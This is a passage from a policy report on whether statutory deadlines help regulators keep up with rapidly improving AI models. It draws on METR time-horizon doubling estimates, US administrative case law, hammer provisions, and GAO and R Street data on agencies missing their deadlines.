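# Do statutory deadlines help regulators keep pace with fast-moving AI capabilities?

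## What a statutory deadline is, and how fast AI abilities change

A statutory deadline is a date or time limit in legislation by which a government agency must begin or finish an action. Legislatures tend to write laws in general terms and leave the binding details to agencies, which can take years to write them, so lawmakers set deadlines to speed this up. In the United States, these deadlines are most common in environmental and public health law. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for instance, Congress gave the Coast Guard one year to issue standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in oil tanks.

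Delay is a bigger problem with artificial intelligence, because the abilities of leading models change within months and an agency may finish a rule for systems that companies have already replaced. On the evidence so far, deadlines help regulators keep up a little. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 overview for members of Congress, draws on studies in which agencies missed statutory deadlines much more often than they met them, but finished rules a few months sooner on average when they had one. One widely cited measure of AI ability now doubles in about the same time. A typical deadline therefore shortens the wait by roughly one doubling, but several others still happen before the rule takes effect. Once the rule is out, the deadline no longer affects it.

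### From a statute to a binding rule

Most US agencies make rules by notice and comment. Agency staff first gather evidence and draft a text. If the rule is significant, meaning that it has large economic or policy effects, the draft goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs normally has up to 90 days to review it. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments, typically for one or two months. Staff have to read the comments and answer the substantial points. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, received more than 50,000 comments on regulating greenhouse gases. A significant rule goes back to the White House for review before the agency issues the final version, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. Companies and advocacy groups can then sue,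 and a court that finds the rule unlawful can send the agency back to an earlier step. The process commonly takes one to two years, not counting lawsuits.

Congress usually sets a deadline for the final rule. Sometimes it also sets one for the proposal, or limits the length of the comment period. None of these deadlines limits how long courts take to resolve challenges to the final rule. An agency short of time can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented.

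US courts expect a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so an agency that rethinks its approach after reading the comments may have to issue a new proposal. In practice, the final rule reflects how the agency understood the technology around the time of the proposal, many months before anyone has to comply, and the technology may change in that time.

In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it. A law in the form of a regulation binds companies directly. The Commission then publishes guidelines on how it interprets the law. Much of the technical detail is in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Because the law also sets the dates when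 companies' duties begin, a late standard can leave them with an obligation and no agreed way to meet it, as lawmakers have already found with the EU's AI Act.

### One word for three duties

People use "deadline" for several obligations that work differently. The most familiar is an order to write a rule by a certain date. For example, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 18 months to issue regulations protecting food against deliberate contamination. Many such deadlines run between 12 and 24 months, though Congress has set some as short as six months and others as long as four years.

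A review clock limits the time a regulator has to decide one application. For example, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to process an application for a generic drug. A new clock starts with each product, so the examiner always reviews the current product, even if the criteria are old. A scheme that required government approval before the release of each AI model would use this kind of clock.

Mandated periodic revision requires an agency to review a standard at fixed intervals and revise it if necessary. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the EPA must review its national air quality standards every five years. The effect of such a mandate depends heavily on its wording. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, the Interior Department opened a review of its environmental procedures in October 2011 and then did nothing more. The relevant provision required agencies to "continue to review"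 their procedures and revise them as necessary. When an environmental group sued, a federal court held in 2017 that this wording created a duty to review but did not clearly create a duty to finish the review, and it declined to order the department to act. A legislature that wants an AI standard revised every year would need to set a date by which the agency must complete its decision.

Evidence about one of these duties does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a legislature cannot infer much about how fast an agency could write a new rule from the fact that its drug examiners decide faster under a deadline. Only periodic revision addresses what happens to a standard after it is first published.

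### What "keeping pace" means

Here, a regulator keeps pace when the assumptions in its standards closely match what current AI models can do. Suppose an agency requires safety tests designed for models that can do an hour of programming work without help. If the models on sale can do a day of it, the tests may miss the behaviour that now matters, and a developer can comply fully without fulfilling the standard's purpose.

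The gap between a rule and the technology it covers has two parts. The first develops while the agency is writing the rule, between when it settles its understanding of the technology and when the rule becomes binding. The second grows after that until somebody revises the rule. A rulemaking deadline can shrink only the first part. Both parts grow faster when models improve faster, so regulators need some measure of AI abilities over time.

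### The time horizon

The most quoted measure of AI abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in March 2025 as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

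To get the number, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

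*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, and *h* is the figure that METR reports. The average conceals a lot of variation. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

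The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its growth can be summarized by its doubling time, and estimates of that time have shortened. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, about 3.6 months.

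At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-month deadline spans five doublings (18 ÷ 3.6), which multiply the horizon by 2^5, or 32. If the trend holds, a model that could do one-hour tasks when the statute passed will have successors that can do 32-hour tasks when the rule is due. The table gives the same conversion for the usual range of deadlines and for METR's other estimates of the doubling time.

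| Estimate of the doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, models since 2019) | about 4-fold | about 7-fold | about 13-fold |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | about 7-fold | about 18-fold | about 48-fold |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | about 17-fold | about 71-fold | about 290-fold |
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026) | about 10-fold | 32-fold | about 100-fold |

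Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, has a time horizon of about an hour. About a year later, METR estimated roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An agency that had started work on a rule with an 18-month deadline when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading model would have seen a roughly twelvefold increase with about six months left. The size of that increase is uncertain, however. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

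On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. By early March she thought this much too conservative. In November METR found public models reaching up to 27 hours. That is close to her original guess, but METR used a new and harder set of tasks, so a direct comparison is unsafe. Legislators writing a rule for models 18 months from now have to make the same kind of forecast, usually with less information.

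### How far to trust the yardstick

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% shift would turn 32-fold growth over 18 months into anything from about 23-fold to 47-fold, which is still rapid. Individual horizons moved much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. Regulators can use the trend to plan how often to revisit a standard, but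 a legal threshold set in hours would depend on an uncertain number. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The 32-fold increase is in task length, and it does not show that models became 32 times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, and so no measure can settle how big an improvement is. Some of this problem appears in METR's own data. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models went from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular. Leading models passed that range some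 time ago, so the objection probably has less force for recent doublings than for early ones.

METR's tasks are also narrow. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Companies can train models intensively on such tasks because the training process can score each attempt automatically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration on its own metrics was concentrated in programming and mathematics, possibly for the same reason. Models do less well on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate newer models "borderline above the bar"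 on the task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Results from ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam derived the extrapolations from a separate index of benchmark scores, so the ratios do not measure an error in METR's tests. They do suggest that a regulator concerned with AI in,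 say, accounting or social work faces slower change than the 3.6-month figure implies. Automated hacking is much closer to the tasks that METR measures.

The horizon does not measure risk. Two models with the same horizon can differ in what they refuse to do, who has access to them and how often they act against instructions, and a safety standard has to address all three. Danger also need not rise steadily with task length. It might barely change over several doublings of the horizon, then jump when models become able to complete some harmful task. A regulator one doubling behind could therefore miss a larger rise in danger than a regulator five doublings behind, depending on when the jump comes.

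## Theory and law: what gives a deadline its force

A legislator who cannot predict what AI models will do in 18 months cannot write detailed technical requirements for them, but can still set a deadline for an agency to write them. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) gives a similar explanation for statutory deadlines in general. Legislatures delegate to agencies because agencies know more about the subject, and a legislature that wrote the rule itself in advance would lose the benefit of that knowledge. Legislatures can more easily control when an agency decides, or how it does so, for example by requiring a public comment period.

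Gersen and O'Connell treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which Congress (the principal) relies on an agency (the agent) that knows more and may want something different, while a court monitors the agency. A deadline makes the monitoring easy. Judges and members of Congress may be unable to tell whether a safety test for AI models is any good, but they can see whether the agency has published one. Gersen and O'Connell, whom Sant'Ambrogio (2011) quotes in *Agency Delays*, think that Congress has more trouble distinguishing good delay from bad than good regulation from bad. A fixed date removes the need to judge delay, but it treats an agency that is thinking hard the same way as one that is stalling.

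Timing also matters because the people in power change. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, imagines a Congress that passes a pollution law for the EPA to carry out. If a president with other priorities takes office before the EPA has written the rules, the new appointees can delay them, and a later Congress can cut the agency's budget or repeal the law. A short deadline helps the lawmakers who passed the statute get the rules issued while they still hold office. Data in *A Race for the Regs* fit this account. From 1995 to 2014, Congress was more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and agencies finished rules faster in those periods, especially rules with a deadline.

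The main harm from a deadline is to the agency's other work. Staff are limited, so when Congress sets a date for one task, managers move people to it from tasks without one. Courts normally let agencies decide how to use their resources, and Gersen and O'Connell point out that deadlines conflict with that principle. In March 2017, for example, two federal courts ordered the EPA to finish rules for 33 categories of pollution source by dates between December 2018 and June 2020. When another group sued over nine more overdue rules, the staff who could have written them were busy with the 33. An agency with a deadline for one AI standard would likewise take people from its other work on AI, including work on hazards that nobody had noticed when the statute passed.

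A deadline can also lower the quality of the decision it speeds up. A missed date is obvious the next day, but the faults of a hurried decision may take years to appear, so officials have a reason to finish on time and accept more mistakes. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) looked for effects on timing and quality in the FDA's new drug approvals, and found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines.

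### Dates chosen with little information

Critics have long argued that legislators are the wrong people to choose these dates. In 1978 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, found substantial noncompliance with every statutory time limit it examined. Edward Tomlinson's report to the Conference suggested that agencies set their own dates instead. In two 1987 law review articles, Alden Abbott argued that statutory deadlines lead to hasty and socially inefficient rules. Abbott preferred dates that agencies choose, or dates that Congress recommends without making them binding. One reason for this view, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that an agency usually knows better than Congress how long it will take to investigate a subject, consult the public and draft a sound rule.

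Congress has sometimes set unrealistic deadlines. It once gave the EPA six months to issue hazardous waste permits to industrial plants. John Quarles, a former deputy head of the agency, told a Senate hearing in 1979 that the chance of the scheme running smoothly in that time was nil. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) describes a worse case. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the Energy Department's application for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. The department applied in 2008, Congress then repeatedly failed to fund the work, and the Commission missed its deadline. By 2012 the department had about $25 million left and estimated that it needed $14 million a month.

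Deadlines that an agency cannot meet can also distort its behaviour. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which has to decide by set dates whether to protect endangered species, asked Congress to cap its funding for that work. It expected to use the cap as a defence when groups sued it for missing deadlines.

Legislators would probably know even less about the right date for an AI standard, because they would have to forecast the technology as well as the agency's workload. Letting agencies set their own dates does not solve this problem, because an agency that does not want to regulate can choose a distant date or none at all. Abbott thought that courts would not enforce self-imposed dates, but they may be binding. Mastrodimos found that most courts that have considered dates in agencies' own regulations treat them as mandatory, although there are few such cases.

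### Delay without a date

Defenders of statutory deadlines reply that an agency without one can delay indefinitely. Sant'Ambrogio notes that an agency can often avoid a duty more easily by acting slowly than by denying the duty exists. Opponents have something definite to challenge when an agency denies a duty, but it can always defend delay as care. In the worst case the agency never issues the rule, which Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat as the extreme form of noncompliance.

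Sant'Ambrogio accepts that agencies need time to analyse evidence and compare policies, and would call extra time reasonable when it improves the decision enough to outweigh the harm from waiting. Other causes of delay have nothing to do with better decisions. Staff may neglect a new subject because they have no experience or contacts in it. They may disagree among themselves, fear the political consequences, or rely on the companies they regulate for information and be reluctant to antagonise them. When the US road safety agency proposed in 1969 to require automatic restraints in cars, such as airbags, manufacturers fought the proposal in court and in Congress. They eventually got Congress to change the law to emphasise recalls of defective cars over standards that force new technology.

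AI has several of these features. It is new to most agencies, and developers hold much of the information a regulator would need. Sant'Ambrogio's test also has a different result when the technology moves fast. Waiting normally gives an agency better evidence, but evidence about AI models goes out of date while the agency is still collecting it, and the harm from waiting grows.

The law is a weak check on delay when Congress has set no date. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US agencies make decisions, requires agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time". Courts give agencies a lot of leeway under this standard. One survey of the cases, cited by the Congressional Research Service, put the line between reasonable and unreasonable delay at several years and found that judges often objected after two or three. On the latest estimate, AI time horizons double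 about seven times in two years. Judges are stricter when lives are at risk. In 1983 a court ruled that three years was too long to wait for a rule on workplace exposure to ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, and gave the agency 30 days to propose one.

A date alone does not guarantee action, and a deadline's force depends on what happens when an agency misses it. In 2005 Congress ordered federal agencies to stop accepting, from May 2008, driving licences that did not meet new security standards, including for boarding aircraft. The government later put off enforcement until May 2025.

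### Suing a late agency

Under US law, missing a deadline has little effect by itself. The agency can still issue the rule, because the Supreme Court will not assume that Congress meant to remove that power unless the statute clearly provides for it. Removing it would harm the public, whom the rule is supposed to protect, and would suit an agency that never wanted to act. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) compares removing the power to telling someone who has put off an unwelcome task that they no longer have to do it.

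The usual remedy for a missed deadline is a lawsuit. Under section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, courts "shall" compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect wilderness from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, not better management in general. Its example of such an action was issuing a rule by a statutory deadline. A deadline therefore turns a general complaint into a claim that a court can hear. Without one, suits over unreasonable delay are very hard to win, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching texts.

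Someone still has to bring the case, and that person must have suffered a concrete harm. A general interest in seeing the government obey the law is not enough. Some fields have plenty of plaintiffs. Between 2005 and 2015, groups filed 141 suits over missed deadlines under the Endangered Species Act, covering 1,441 species. It is less clear who could sue over late AI rules. A company waiting for a standard it must follow could probably show a financial loss, but a member of the public worried about a future accident might struggle to show any harm yet.

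Once a case is in court, the result depends partly on where it is. Most courts judge delay by the test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, or *TRAC*, a 1984 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The plaintiffs wanted the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds for alleged overcharging. The judges listed six considerations:

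1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. Any timetable in the statute helps to define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when it affects human health and welfare than when it affects economic interests.
4. The court should consider how an order would affect the agency's more urgent work.
5. It should consider how much the delay harms the people who are waiting.
6. It can find a delay unreasonable without finding any bad faith.

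The Commission had already taken five years, but the court declined to order a decision because the Commission promised it was now moving quickly.

The D.C. Circuit applies the same test when an agency has missed a statutory deadline, and the missed deadline counts against the agency but does not decide the case. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly missed its 180-day deadline for generic drug applications. The court still refused to intervene because the FDA was behind on all such applications, and an order would have moved one company to the front of the queue and everyone else back a place.

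The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, took a stricter line in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999). The Interior Department had missed a one-year deadline to designate protected habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish. It argued that it could not meet all its deadlines because Congress had frozen spending on the work for 13 months, leaving a backlog. The court ruled that this did not matter. It reasoned that "unreasonably delayed" in the Administrative Procedure Act covers cases without a fixed date, where judges may weigh the circumstances. An agency that misses a fixed date has "unlawfully withheld" action, and judges must order it to act because the law says they "shall" do so. The D.C. Circuit disagrees, because another section of the act preserves the courts' traditional power to refuse relief on grounds of fairness.

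Wu calls the strict view an outlier. Sylvester counts the Fourth and Ninth Circuits as following the Tenth, and the Eighth as following the D.C. Circuit, which looks more like an open split. The Supreme Court has not resolved it. Sylvester prefers the strict rule because judges who balance the six factors can override a choice Congress has already made. The strongest argument against it is that judges see only the case before them, so an order that looks easy to obey may take staff from a more important rule that nobody has sued over.

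This matters for AI because many statutes send challenges to the D.C. Circuit, some of them exclusively, so a deadline for an AI standard might be only one factor among six. The queue argument in *Barr* would be weaker against a rule that covers a whole industry, since no identical applicants are waiting behind it, but the agency could still point to other urgent rules. An agency might also argue that it could not possibly have met the deadline. The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"* summarises the view of Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, two Harvard law professors, that agencies have wide freedom to put off decisions but that statutory deadlines can restrict it. They also think that missing a truly unrealistic deadline may be lawful.

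Relief also comes late, because plaintiffs can sue only after the deadline has passed. They usually win a new deadline, which the agency may miss as well. In 1984 a court criticised the EPA's "egregious" delay on rules that were by then six years overdue. Another judge called a delay of 16 months "highly irresponsible". Courts can demand progress reports or hold officials in contempt, but they rarely punish anyone. Wu cites research that found four occasions when judges briefly jailed federal officials.

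### Why a judge cannot write the rule

A court can order a late agency to issue a rule but has "no power to specify what the action must be", as the Supreme Court put it in *Norton*. The principle is older than the Administrative Procedure Act. Nineteenth-century judges could order an official to perform a definite duty that involved no judgment. If the duty involved judgment, they could order the official to decide, but they could not say how. In 1943 the grocery chain Safeway complained that the wartime Office of Price Administration had not answered its petitions by the statutory deadline. The court ordered the Administrator to use his discretion, "without any direction as to the manner" in which he should use it.

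Judges who drafted the rule themselves would be taking over a job that Congress gave to the agency, usually because the job requires technical knowledge that judges lack.

The limit lets a reluctant agency obey the order by issuing a weak rule, which opponents then have to challenge in a second case about its content. In that case judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation, a lenient standard that many weak rules can meet. A deadline for an AI standard can thus force an agency to publish something, but it gives nobody a right to a test that suits current models.

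### Hammer provisions: a consequence without a lawsuit

Congress can avoid the courts by writing the penalty for a missed deadline into the statute. Lawyers call such a clause a hammer provision, and the standard example is in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Congress gave the EPA 32 months to determine whether a ban on disposing of certain hazardous wastes on land was necessary to protect health and the environment. If the EPA did not find the ban unnecessary within that time, it would take effect automatically. A similar clause for injecting waste into deep wells set a limit of 45 months.

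A company can normally carry on as before until a rule arrives, so it has reason to slow the agency down. The 1984 law changed that incentive. If the EPA was late, a total ban would have taken away waste companies' cheapest methods, so they had good reason to want the rules on time. The EPA also had to act to prevent a total ban if it thought one too harsh.

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 set a milder consequence for missing a deadline. The FDA had 12 months to propose rules on food labels and health claims, and another 12 to make them final. If it missed the second date, its proposals would become binding before it had corrected them in response to public comments. That would worry food companies hoping to change the draft, and an FDA that saw faults in it, but an agency that liked its draft could let the deadline pass.

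The Congressional Research Service concludes that hammers are fairly effective at getting agencies to meet their dates, more so than ordinary deadlines. It found no reported court decision in which someone sued directly to compel action under a hammer, which it attributes partly to how well hammers work and partly to how seldom Congress uses them. Because hammers are rare, the evidence is also thin. Congress probably saves them for the matters it cares about most, and agencies might have hurried on those anyway.

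One case study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that, in moving quickly, the agency neglected its other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time to settle some of the scientific questions. Congress can also penalize an agency financially, which avoids imposing a default rule on companies. In a transport spending law for 1988, it withheld part of the budget of certain offices until they issued a final rule. But this takes money from an agency that may be late because it has too little.

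The default is difficult to choose. Sylvester notes that it must be bad enough to make the agency act, but not so bad that Congress would object if it took effect. Members of Congress must also agree on its details, though they often delegate because they cannot agree or lack the expertise. If the agency then misses the deadline for reasons beyond its control, a rule that nobody thought was right takes effect.

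A good default is harder to design when AI capabilities change quickly. Suppose Congress banned the release of AI models above some level of ability unless an agency issued safety rules within two years. Developers would want the rules, which is the attraction of the 1984 approach. But Congress would have fixed the level at the start, and two years later the ban might cover ordinary products as well as the leading models. Under the 1990 approach, the agency writes the default, so it is newer, but it would still be about a year old when it became binding.

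### Rewarding an agency for being on time

Wu argues that penalties work badly on an agency that is willing to act but short of staff. Such an agency must either move people from other important work, miss the date and risk a lawsuit, or publish a weaker rule that a court is more likely to strike down. Wu proposes rewarding agencies that meet their deadlines by having courts review their rules less strictly. Late rules would get the usual review.

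Wu would relax arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which judges check whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its decision. Agencies prepare for this review by building long records and answering comments in detail, which takes time. Congress could remove this review for rules issued on time, or limit it to a few factors named in the statute.

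Gersen and O'Connell wrote in 2008 that some courts already relaxed their review of a decision's substance when the agency had been working to a deadline. Wu searched federal appeals decisions up to March 2024 and found only two out of 103 that suggested this. The search would miss judges who are lenient without saying so, but agencies cannot plan around unstated leniency. Courts do sometimes let an agency skip public comment when a deadline is very short. They have accepted this for deadlines of 49 and 60 days and rejected it for 12, 14 and 18 months, so the exception would not cover most statutory deadlines. Skipping comment can also make a rule harder to defend, because it leaves the agency with a thinner record.

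Wu would have Congress write the reward into the statute because judges left to infer it would apply it unevenly. They would have to guess whether lawmakers set a date because they valued speed over polish or only to stop the agency from shirking. If judges inferred the reward whenever a statute set a date, legislators could also set short deadlines to avoid the normal safeguards without openly voting to remove them. Congress has often restricted court review in other fields, including immigration, but it has not tied a restriction to meeting a deadline, so nobody knows how agencies would respond.

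The proposal could be useful for AI standards because it addresses the delay caused by litigation over the final rule, which ordinary deadlines do not. Lighter review would make a successful challenge less likely, but it would also protect a bad rule. If the agency hurriedly adopted a test that measured the wrong thing, neither developers nor safety groups could easily get a court to overturn it. Wu answers that agencies would still have their internal checks and review by other parts of the government, and that the harm from a flawed rule has to be weighed against the harm from having none.

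That answer assumes an agency that shares the legislature's aims. An agency that opposed regulating AI could publish an empty rule a day before the deadline and still receive the protection. For this reason, Wu says the reward may never suit an agency in serious conflict with Congress. The reward is also unnecessary where an agency has enough staff to finish on time. An agency with too few people to write even a hurried rule would still need more money from Congress.

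## How often agencies meet their deadlines

Agencies often miss statutory deadlines, and judges rarely punish them for it. In most counts of US statutory deadlines, agencies met fewer than half. The share ranges from none to nearly half because researchers counted different duties in different ways. Anyone forecasting whether an AI rule will arrive on time needs to know which count is closest to that case.

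### Clean air

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the EPA's duties under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Its report, *Clean Air Act* (2005), covers three parts of the law, on general air quality, toxic pollutants and acid rain. GAO worked from a list of legal requirements that EPA officials had verified, so it could include duties the agency had never started. By April 2005 the deadlines for 338 required actions had passed. The EPA had completed 37 on time and 256 late, and had not finished the other 45.

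The share of deadlines the EPA met varied across parts of the law: 8 of 26 on acid rain (31%), 16 of 83 on general air quality (19%) and 13 of 229 on toxic pollutants (6%). The acid rain work mostly concerned one industry, power generation, while the work on toxic pollutants required standards for 174 categories of pollution source across many industries.

A year later, GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006) listed 453 required actions on toxic pollutants, of which the EPA had completed 12 on time and 202 late. Another 89 were overdue and 150 were not yet due. The EPA had completed about 4% of the 303 due actions on time, and the true share is probably lower, because GAO counted finished actions that had no deadline as on time. The two GAO counts overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

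An agency that misses most of its deadlines can still issue many rules. In the 20 years before the 1990 amendments, when the EPA had to decide for itself which toxic pollutants to regulate, it issued standards for seven. Between 1993 and 2004 it issued 96 standards covering 158 categories of large industrial source, and was late for 154 of those categories. The deadlines were not the only reason for the faster pace. Congress had also named the pollutants and let the EPA base its standards on the best existing pollution controls without first working out the health risks. But GAO thought the deadlines had helped by giving the agency a structure for a very large set of tasks.

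### Vehicle safety

Car safety regulators, like AI regulators, often have to work out how to test technology that companies are still developing. In 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to write 22 rules and 19 reports. By April 2022, NHTSA had finished all the reports but only six of the rules, according to GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022). All six rules were late and only two of the reports were on time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

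NHTSA's own figures look better. Its *Rulemaking Status Report* from December 2024 lists 38 of 57 rulemaking mandates as complete: 17 of 21 from the 2012 law, 17 of 25 from the 2015 law and 4 of 11 from a 2021 law. Some of this is real progress, since NHTSA issued 37 final rules in the three years before the report. But NHTSA also counts differently, with 46 mandates in the two older laws compared with GAO's 22 rules. Completing a mandate also doesn't always produce a binding rule. One of the four completed mandates from the 2021 law required only an advance notice on the safety of car seatbacks, which is a request for comments before the agency has drafted a proposal.

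Congress requires these updates at least twice a year, but NHTSA had not issued a new one by January 21, 2026. The Congressional Research Service was still using the December 2024 figures in March 2026. NHTSA had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, so it has probably not sped up.

Some of the delays caused further delays. The 2015 law called for standards on how much fuel tyres waste and how well they grip wet roads. NHTSA measured the tyres on sale in 2017 but had still not proposed a rule by the end of 2024. By then the data no longer matched the market, and the agency was measuring again. NHTSA also proposed a rule on reporting vehicle defects in 2016, then decided it needed a second proposal because so much time had passed since the first.

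Other mandates depended on technology that was not ready. The 2021 law calls for cars that can detect a drunk driver and prevent a crash, but at the end of 2024 no car on sale had such a system. Congress could make the same mistake with AI by ordering a standard test for a dangerous ability before a reliable test exists.

### Counts across the whole government

The broadest count is in Scott Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, published in 2015 by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Atherley wrote a program to collect entries from the Unified Agenda, a regular government list of rules in preparation, in which agencies record any deadline and the date of each step. The program collected more than 4,320 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014, of which 2,684 had usable information. Agencies met 47.4% of those 2,684 and missed about 1,410. Atherley's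 conclusion gives the number missed as nearly 1,300, which is probably a mistake because it is close to the number met.

Atherley gave agencies the benefit of the doubt. The study counted an interim final rule as a final rule. If an entry gave only the month, Atherley assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. Where possible, the study left out rules that were late because of a lawsuit or with the approval of Congress.

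The roughly 1,640 deadlines without usable information create more uncertainty. The overall share of deadlines met would be 29% if agencies missed all of them and 67% if they met all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the 47% figure is less precise than it looks.

The gap between Atherley's figures and GAO's is widest for the EPA. Atherley found that it met 64.5% of its deadlines, the highest share among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, while GAO found that it met 11% under the Clean Air Act. The two periods overlap heavily, and Atherley found that the EPA met 76% from 1996 to 2000, so different years cannot explain the gap. The more likely reasons are that Atherley relied on the agency's own entries and covered all its laws, while GAO started from the statute and looked at some of the EPA's hardest work. GAO's figure is therefore the better guide to how often an agency would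 meet deadlines for a difficult new set of rules.

The share of deadlines met also varies a lot by year. Agencies had 188 deadlines in 2000 and met more than 70% of them. In 2011 they had 180 and met fewer than 35%. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from two large new laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on finance. Atherley also cites a 2012 report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which examined 159 rules with statutory deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies missed 78% of those deadlines.

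The totals often quoted for Dodd-Frank are poor evidence of how often agencies miss deadlines. Wu writes that the act required more than 400 rules within a year and that agencies had written 224 by May 2023, not all of them final. The figure of 224 comes from a tracker on the House Financial Services Committee's website. Accounts differ on how many of the 400 rules had deadlines, and the 2023 count does not show how many were written on time. Atherley's rate for 2011 is better evidence, although it combines financial and health rules.

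| Count | What it covers | Number | On time | Late or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2005 | Clean Air Act duties due by April 2005 | 338 | 37 (11%) | 256 late, 45 unfinished |
| GAO, 2006 | Air toxics duties due by April 2006 | 303 | 12 (4%) | 202 late, 89 unfinished |
| GAO, 2022 | Vehicle safety rules ordered in 2012 and 2015, as of April 2022 | 22 | 0 | 6 late, 16 unfinished |
| NHTSA, December 2024 | Vehicle safety mandates from the 2012, 2015 and 2021 laws | 57 | Not given | 38 finished, 19 unfinished |
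| Atherley | Statutory deadlines, all agencies, 1995–2014 | 2,684 | 47% | 53% |
| Atherley | Court-ordered deadlines, same period | Just under 600 | Nearly 80% | About 20% |
| Public Citizen, cited by Atherley | Rules subject to deadlines in 2011 | 159 | 22% | 78% |
| House committee tracker, cited by Wu | Dodd-Frank rules, as of May 2023 | Over 400 | Not given | 224 written, some not final |

### How late the rules are

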